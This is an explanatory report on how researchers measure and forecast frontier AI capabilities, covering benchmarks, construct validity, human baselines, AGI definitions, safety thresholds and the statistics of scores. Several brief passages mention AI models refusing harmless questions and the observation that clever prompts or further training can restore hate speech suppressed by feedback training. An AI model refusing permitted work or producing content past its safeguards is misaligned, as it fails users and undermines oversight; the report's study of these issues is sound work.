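# How researchers describe and forecast the capabilities of frontier AI systems

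## What describing and forecasting a frontier AI system involves

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software and tools it runs with. At the end of 2026, the leading ones come from OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Describing such a system means establishing its capabilities, which are what it can do under stated conditions. These may differ a good deal from its score on one test or from what ordinary users get out of it. Forecasting means estimating what later systems will be able to do, and when.

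*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the American policy research organisation RAND, is a good guide to the field. It describes the main forecasting methods and assesses how much trust each deserves. The review concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, but most of its points also apply to forecasts of less advanced abilities. Language models wrote most of the draft, and the human authors directed the work, checked citations and revised the text. Newer systems have surpassed the benchmark scores in the review, which date from early 2026, but its account of methods is less out of date.

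### How developers build and run these systems

Every frontier system is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn such a network into a product. They first collect and filter an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples. The network typically predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after its errors so that later predictions improve. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, and by 2025 the largest runs had probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup>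 calculations.

Pretraining yields a "base model" with broad knowledge, which developers then refine, partly with worked examples and human ratings. Much recent progress, though, comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can mark right or wrong. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, the program marks the attempt, and the training algorithm makes successful approaches more likely. A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that this method would produce systems with superhuman but narrow skill at abstract problems whose answers are easy to verify.

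Working at length uses more inference compute, the calculations a trained model performs while working on a task. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. It is unclear how much performance can improve this way. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, which means that each further step up in performance requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

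The last component is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. With a scaffold, a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. The same weights can do more with a better scaffold or more inference compute, even months after training has finished. A description of a result that mentions only the model therefore omits part of what produced it.

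### What systems do now, how fast that changes, and what comes by a given date

Researchers measure systems to find out what they can do now. To find out how fast capabilities are changing, they need comparable measurements of systems from different dates. To forecast what systems will do by 2030, they also need a reason to expect the change to continue, speed up or slow down.

Describing what AI systems can do now can go much better than forecasting what they will do, as FrontierMath shows. This benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems, has more than 350 mathematics problems. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* records that the best score in spring 2026 was 50%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98% on Tier 4, the hardest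 part of the benchmark. The two scores cover different sets of problems, so they give only a rough rate of improvement, but it is plainly very fast. Experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study, cited by Bengio and colleagues, had put even odds on systems reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems, which are easier than those in Tier 4. The experts could look up how systems scored at the time, but their forecasts were still off by years.

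Forecasts can also be unclear about which event they predict. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the similar-sounding "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later.

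### The kinds of evidence

Most of the numbers used to describe frontier AI systems come from benchmarks, which are easy to repeat and make systems easy to compare. Benchmark results are also used to calculate summary measures such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single score for a model estimated from many benchmarks, and the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system has a given chance of completing. The standing worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A model that scores 95% on a reasoning test may reason well, or it may have learned the test's format. It may even have seen the questions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, cite a finding that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on one popular benchmark 57% of the time.

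Trends in inputs are a second source of evidence for forecasts. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which would compound to roughly 3,000-fold over five years. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a further factor of two to six each year, according to a 2024 estimate. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, link compute and data to a model's error on its training task, but how that error relates to useful work is much less clear. Sarma and colleagues also treat investment as an implicit forecast, since companies would be unlikely to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres unless they expected a great deal from them, though a company may also spend that much because it fears a rival.

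Observing real work comes closer to what most people want to know. Researchers can randomly assign workers to use AI or go without, give systems real freelance projects, or watch an AI agent own and operate a café, as in one experiment that Epoch AI has praised. Such studies are slow and often small, but they catch errors that self-reports miss. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed greatly since then, so the trial is now more useful as evidence that people can misjudge how AI affects their work than as a measure of the effect itself.

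Expert judgement comes from surveys, prediction markets and forecasting platforms. It can reflect information that no data series contains, but the people counted as experts vary widely. Of the 421 forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares five kinds of expert. All five had come to expect AGI sooner in recent years, and none had forecasts that seemed especially reliable.

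Models and scenarios combine the other kinds of evidence with explicit assumptions. An influential model from 2020 estimated when developers could afford as much computation as the human brain performs, and put the median arrival of AGI around 2050. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in that assumption can move the answer by decades. A scenario narrates one possible course of events. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in 2025, which follows AI systems as they take over AI research. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Two of the three had helped write the scenario, so they were assessing their own predictions, but few scenarios are detailed enough to be assessed this way.

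Sarma and colleagues rate these signals by how consistent and independent they are. They rate compute trends, capital investment and the general movement towards earlier dates high, the continuation of scaling laws medium, and economic forecasts and specific dates low, although a specific date is what most people ask for. The high rating for investment seems generous because, as they point out, the firms spending the most often make the boldest claims, so the spending and the claims are hardly independent.

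### Who does the work and who acts on it

Developers test their own systems and usually publish the first scores. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have the best access to their systems, but they also have an interest in reporting high scores. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that outside evaluators often obtain substantially lower scores than developers report.

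Outside evaluators also work under constraints. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and evaluated it on five tasks. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds benchmarks, collects data on compute and publishes forecasts. Government testers include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British institute has evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023 and at first shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It published its first public overview in December 2025. Smaller groups that focus on forecasting include the Forecasting Research Institute, the platform Metaculus and the AI Futures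 Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

Some people who use this work must soon make decisions based on it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when AI makes overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the available evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. This dispute over measurement therefore matters for the company's safety commitments and for what its shareholders should expect.

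### Why it is hard

AI models are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar, an unevenness usually called jaggedness. An employer can safely assume that someone with a doctorate in mathematics can follow furniture instructions, but the same assumption isn't safe for an AI model that is good at mathematics. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks within the model's range, and substantially worse work on a task outside it.

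The frontier has advanced a long way since then, but it is still jagged. In spring 2026, Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems in which step of the manual each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40%, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). In November 2026, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Strengths also differ between developers' models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page shows that Claude models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall scores predict.

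Because capabilities are jagged, a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be close to general competence or far from it, depending on which domains remain. However, scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests that this may reflect some underlying general ability, or that companies may be working on every domain at once, and does not choose between the two explanations. The difference matters for forecasts because, if the second explanation is right, weak spots could last for years in domains where no company has trained its systems.

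Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and later models bunched together in the high 80s. Replacements are harder to build because few short, easily graded written tasks remain on which human experts still beat the best systems. METR had the same problem with its time horizons. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, and by August Epoch AI was describing the measure as saturated. METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most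 relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Outsiders also lack some of the information they need. Developers often have stronger models than the ones they sell. In 2025, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Public results therefore lag behind the real frontier, and outsiders have to guess by how much. They often have to guess at training data and compute too, which makes it harder to plot capability against compute. Bengio and colleagues could say only that OpenAI "likely" used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

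Researchers with privileged access to a developer may still be unable to publish what they see or be sure what it means. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what readers may and may not see. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen it remained significantly uncertain.

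## Deciding what a capability claim must specify

Some of this uncertainty would remain even if everyone could see the evidence, because a claim such as "the model can do research" can mean several things. It could mean that someone once found a prompt and a scaffold with which the model produced a publishable result, or that the model produces such results most of the time. It could also mean that ordinary users get such results, even though they write worse prompts and give up sooner, or that laboratories discover more after adopting the model. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

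### What "can do" means

Philosophers have long argued about what it takes for a person to be able to do something. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts one of their answers to language models. On this view, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

The running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A single verdict is weak evidence either way, because he could guess correctly without any expertise, or have the expertise and make a mistake in a dim room. Even a long run of correct verdicts can mislead, because he may have memorised which of these vases are fakes, or may be sorting them by condition when the fakes happen to be in worse condition.

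Language models have the same problems. A better prompt can greatly improve a model's answers without any change to its weights. In one case Harding and Sharadin cite, three simple rules about wording largely explained an older model's high score on a test of logical inference. The model did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that those rules would give the wrong answer.

By their full definition, a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions (the prompt, the scaffold and so on), it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. The "best explained" clause replaces trying, and it doesn't require the model to want anything. It also suggests testing whether the output changes when a relevant part of the input changes and stays the same when only the wording does. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should answer 58 when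 23 becomes 24, and still 57 when the question asks for "the sum of" the two original numbers. A model instructed to print 57 whatever happens also gets the original question right, but it still prints 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

An evaluator who follows this account discards the trials in which the model didn't attempt the task, counts successes among the rest, repeats this under several sets of conditions, and checks whether the model succeeds reliably under any of them. On this account, a model that refuses a task may still be capable of it. Training on human feedback makes models much less likely to produce hate speech, but clever prompts or a little further training can often bring it back. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the feedback mostly changes how often the model tries, and that the capability survives. Similarly, a perfect content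 filter would leave the model's capability in place, though the filtered product would lack it.

The phrase "some set of background conditions" makes positive claims much easier to establish than negative ones. One good prompt can be enough to show that a model can do something, but after a hundred failed prompts, the next one might still work. "The model cannot do X" therefore means "nobody who tried this hard got it to do X", and the claim should specify how hard they tried. It should also specify what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture and count tools among the conditions, while a buyer usually cares about the whole system.

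### What a score depends on

Nobody observes a capability directly. Researchers observe scores, and Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score as:

*Y*<sub>*m,b,v,p,r,j,t*</sub> = *h*<sub>*b,v*</sub>(*θ*<sub>*m,t*</sub>; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*<sub>*m,b,v,p,r,j,t*</sub>

*Y* is the score, and *θ* (theta) is the model's underlying ability, which may have several dimensions. The function *h* turns that ability into an expected score on a given version of a benchmark, and *ε* (epsilon) is the remaining error, such as chance. The other letters stand for the circumstances of the test.

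| Symbol | Meaning | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | The model | This is usually the only term that a headline mentions |
| *b* | The benchmark | A model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at furniture manuals |
| *v* | The benchmark's version | MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options from MMLU and demands more reasoning |
| *p* | The protocol, meaning the prompts and scaffold | Tools and repeated turns can raise a score without any change to the weights |
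| *r* | The inference budget | More tokens or attempts can raise scores and even change which model comes out ahead |
| *j* | The judge or scoring procedure | The same answers can get different marks from a different AI grader |
| *t* | The date of the observation | A developer may update a model without changing its name |

Costa uses this equation to track what a score depends on and to show what a comparison assumes, but doesn't fit it to data. If only *m* differs between two scores, the gap reflects the models and some noise. If the scaffold and budget also changed, the models may be equally capable despite the gap. GPT-6 Astra outscored its predecessor on OSWorld 2.0 with roughly half the time per task, so extra time, at least, can't explain the gain.

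Several terms can also change together without anyone noticing. Harding and Sharadin mention that GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because it had begun to format its code differently and the scoring procedure couldn't handle the new format. A chart of those scores would have shown a decline in ability when there was only a mismatch between *t* and *j*. Costa audited the public record and found such gaps and changes common enough to undermine many trend lines.

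### Whether the test measures the ability

A fully specified score can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which can't be measured directly as height can. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models, with 29 experts reviewing 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. In its account, a benchmark's designers choose a phenomenon, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning, then a task to represent it, such as school word problems, and then a metric, such as whether the final number is exactly right.

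Many designers justified these choices poorly. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted ones.

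One way to check a test's validity is to see whether its tasks cover the whole ability. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score is little evidence of the ability to solve problems with awkward numbers. Another way is to see whether the test resembles the setting in which people will use the model. A model that will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies needs a test that includes many such reviews.

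Researchers can also compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. Scores on these tests should also correlate less strongly with scores on tests of unrelated abilities, which is called discriminant validity. Otherwise, the three tests may only show that some models are better at everything.

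Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and models do worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals had leaked into training data. Even so, they judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. Citing it as evidence of "logical reasoning" is more questionable. In cases like this, narrowing the claim takes much less work than building a better test.

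### What a fair human baseline needs

A claim that a system is "human-level" must also specify which humans it is compared with. Most adults can't write a working program, so a system could beat the average adult at programming and still be useless to a software company. Costa asks researchers to define the participants and their expertise, match the tools and time given to humans and AI, repeat the measurements, report uncertainty and document whom they excluded. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also asks them to report how they recruited people and how the human test differed from the AI test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why.

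Few published human baselines are well specified. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle both images and text. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 human baselines and also found shortcomings. A companion paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, concludes that current methods can't robustly support the frequent claims of "super-human" performance.

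Experts disagree about whether humans and models should be compared under the same conditions. Costa wants matched tools and time. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can handicap one side, so each should get the conditions that suit it best. Their rule seems better for finding out which is more able, but on its own it would let an evaluator give the model a thousand attempts. The evaluator still has to hold something equal, and for an employer deciding whether a person or a model should do a job, the most useful choice is probably cost.

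### Levels, profiles and thresholds

A claim about one ability can be a single sentence, but describing a whole system requires a way to organise many such claims. The best-known scheme comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, in which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system (later renamed "Exceptional") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins,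 as Superhuman but narrow.

The ladder gives policymakers a shared vocabulary, much as the levels of driving automation do for cars, and lets them discuss stages well short of AGI. But it has only two grades of breadth, "narrow" and "general", which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead offers graded levels of generality, one of which requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains.

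More seriously, Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. Because AI abilities are uneven, the choice of tasks could determine a system's level. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system is Competent.

A profile shows how uneven a system's abilities are. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test results, and make each worth up to ten points.

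| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The individual domain scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, but a reader couldn't tell either from its total of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the domain scores alongside the total. They also admit that weighting the domains equally is only one reasonable choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence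 requires adequacy in every domain, because an extreme deficit in one usually impairs the whole.

Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that tests designed for people may not be valid for machines. How well a person remembers a string of digits is informative partly because it tends to go with other abilities, which may not be true of a language model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the profile for specifying its human reference group precisely, but points out that the definition leaves open whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

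Researchers also disagree about whether to count tools as part of a system's capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as "contortions" that hide a model's poor memory. This view helps predict where a system will fail, for instance on work that takes weeks. But a customer who wants correct answers may not care whether they come from the weights or a search engine, and Morris and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI should ignore how a system gets its results. Even so, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the ladder by Google researchers, moves towards profiles by proposing a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

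Developers' safety frameworks mostly use thresholds rather than a ladder or a profile. Each threshold specifies a capability and what the company commits to do once a model has it. Morris and colleagues describe the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which defines AI Safety Levels modeled on biosafety levels. Each level pairs dangerous capabilities with measures for containing or deploying the model. Hendrycks and colleagues name several capabilities that could serve as thresholds, including engineering a pandemic pathogen and carrying out all of AI research without human input. A system might acquire these capabilities before or after it qualifies as AGI.

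How much reliability evaluators should require depends on the decision behind the threshold. A coding assistant that succeeds once in fifty attempts is useless, but a model that succeeds that often at designing a pathogen could cause a catastrophe. Whose ability matters also depends on the decision. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it, since a model that can't write malware alone might still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some.

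However, thresholds are hard to test. Building a model that might have a dangerous capability, just to measure it, could be dangerous or unethical. Morris and colleagues add that a public test could help malicious people train for the ability it measures. People can also disagree about what a threshold's wording means, as they have over whether Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. A company that must act when it crosses a threshold also has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour.

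### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating capability as the main source of danger. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), splits the "slippery" concept of intelligence into capability and power. Capability is what a system could do, and power is roughly what it is in a position to bring about. For example, a model may be able to trade shares very well, but it cannot affect the market until somebody gives it an account.

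*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay by dkalish, contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's position with the view that more capable systems inevitably become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that inference and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices for real-world power. Good test results similarly do not guarantee usefulness. AI can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan observes in a slide presentation, answering bar exam questions is not a lawyer's job.

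The distinction between capability and power is right as a rule for writing claims, since a capability claim should imply nothing about what access a system has or how widely people use it. It is less convincing as a prediction that power will stay far behind capability. Dkalish replies that profit and competition between the United States and China will push companies past many of the obstacles. Some capabilities also make the distinction less clear, since a system that is good at breaking into computers may gain access that nobody chose to give it.

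### Making "the model can do research" testable

No result could show this claim to be false as it is worded. If the model fails at one project, a defender can suggest a better prompt or a different kind of research. Harding and Sharadin list novel scientific discovery among the capabilities that may never have a good benchmark, because people don't understand it well enough to define success in advance. A testable version has to be narrower. The changes below specify one element at a time, using invented figures.

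1. The task changes from "research" to "reduce the compute needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy". This leaves out choosing what to study, so the claim no longer covers it.
2. "The model" becomes a particular release, in a named scaffold, without internet access.
3. Success becomes a saving of at least 10%. A program reruns the training and checks accuracy on hidden data, and a researcher looks for cheating.
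4. The budget becomes 24 hours, eight chips and $1,000 of inference compute per attempt.
5. "Can" becomes "succeeds on the first attempt in more than half of such tasks", tested on 100 unpublished tasks drawn at random from a defined collection.

The claim is now that this release, with this scaffold and budget, makes the required saving on the first attempt in more than half of the tasks in the collection. If it succeeds on 40 of the 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, and the claim is very probably false. If it succeeds on 55, the interval runs from about 45% to 65%, and more tasks are needed to decide whether the claim is true.

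Changing one element of a claim can change whether a system meets it. A system that succeeds on 30% of first attempts fails the test above, but it would succeed on 97% of tasks if it had ten independent attempts at each and needed only one success. Replacing "more than half" with "at least as often as experienced engineers" would require a human baseline and a decision about whether the engineers get the same chips and 24 hours. The claim could also be true while Anthropic's threshold remained far off, because that threshold concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole, and making training runs cheaper is only one part of what AI researchers do.

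## Running benchmarks and reading their scores

Even a claim that specifies its task, budget and success rate needs a test, and the choices made at each step of the test can change the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the procedure for tests that a program or another AI model can mark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published it as a guide for outside testers.

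### From question to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a new model answers graduate-level science questions. The evaluator writes down what counts as such a question, looks for an existing benchmark that fits this definition and is neither saturated nor far too hard, and reads some of its questions. Say the evaluator chooses a benchmark with 1,000 questions.

The next step is to set up the scaffold, which for written questions can be a short program that sends each question and collects the answer. Tests of longer work need a more elaborate scaffold. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes the one used for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects. The model works inside an isolated computer with no internet access, where it can run code and take up to 500 turns per task.

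The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator tries out different instructions, answer formats and settings on questions that won't count toward the final score. A prompt chosen because it did well on the final test questions will partly fit the peculiarities of those questions, so the score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network considers choosing prompts this way one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five questions for free experimentation, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 1,000 questions, that could mean 5, 795 and 200. A benchmark of 200 questions would have only 40 to 60 left for the final test.

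Evaluators should mark every model's answers by the same rules, but they don't always need to give every model the same prompt. A shared prompt works for comparing models under equal conditions. To find out the most each model can do, evaluators have to tune the prompt for each one.

The evaluator also sets a budget, usually as a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that models process and generate. Artificial Analysis allows models without reasoning up to 16,384 output tokens, and reasoning models as many as their developers permit. Reasoning models from different companies can therefore have different limits.

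A small trial run catches bugs before they waste money in the full run. If the trial score is far below the developer's own, the company hosting the model may be serving a degraded version. In the full run, the evaluator should ask each question several times, because a model can answer the same question differently even at its most predictable setting. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of 66 complex tasks at a computer's command line, but asks each of the 3,000 questions in its factual knowledge test only once.

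A program can mark a numerical answer or run tests on code. Another model usually marks memos and slide decks, and evaluators check a sample of its marks against human ones. Different versions of a test can give very different results. OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench, which tests routine work across business software. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 69% for the same model on the firm's own version, which uses private tasks and gives credit for partly finished work.

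Finally, evaluators read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. A model may have solved a problem but been marked wrong because of how it formatted the answer, or it may have refused a harmless question. The total score doesn't show either problem. In large runs, evaluators use other models to scan the transcripts, then check a sample of the findings by hand.

### What 70% on 200 questions means

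If the model answers 140 of the 200 final questions correctly, it scores 70%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a proportion *p* on *n* questions, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 64% to 76%.

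Now suppose a second model scores 75% on a separate sample of 200 questions. Its standard error is about 3.1 points, and the standard error of the gap between the models is √(3.2² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points. The interval for the five-point gap runs from about −4 to +14. The second model could be much better or slightly worse than the first, so the gap is almost no help in choosing between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the evaluator would need around 1,250 questions for each model.

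Asking both models the same questions helps, because neither can get an easier set by luck. The precision of the comparison then depends on how often the models disagree. If the rival solves 14 questions that the first model misses, and misses 4 that the first model solves, the gap is still five points, but its standard error is only 2.1 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 9. If they disagree on 70 questions, 40 in the rival's favour and 30 against, the standard error is 4.2 points and the result is again inconclusive.

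*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton University researchers submitted to the US standards agency NIST, discusses two sources of chance in a benchmark score: which questions the benchmark contains, and which answers the model happens to give. Repeating the questions reduces only the chance in the answers. If a model had a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, five runs would cut the standard error from 3.2 points to 1.4. If it always solved the same 140 questions and always missed the other 60, the standard error would stay at 3.2. Real models are somewhere in between. Using results from 22 frontier AI models, NIST found that more elaborate statistical models often measure this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

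Many published gaps between models' scores are too small to mean much. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the gap is between one and two tasks. The standard error of each score is probably between 3.5 and 6 points, even with three runs per task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that on some benchmarks, in areas such as finance and legal reasoning, as little as 3 points separates the top 15 models. Unless those benchmarks are very large, the order of the models is mostly due to chance.

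### How scores go wrong

Larger samples don't correct a bias in the test itself, such as contamination, where questions or answers leak into the training data. The usual sign, as with GSM8K, is a lower score on new questions of the same kind. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have read about those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another version from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. Astra's perfect score was a poor guide to its performance on new vulnerabilities, though contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer ones may also have been harder to exploit.

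Keeping questions private is the main defence against contamination. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions in its factual knowledge test private, and compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, whereas contamination would have made them higher. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has also begun testing models on data withheld from them, starting with models that handle both images and text.

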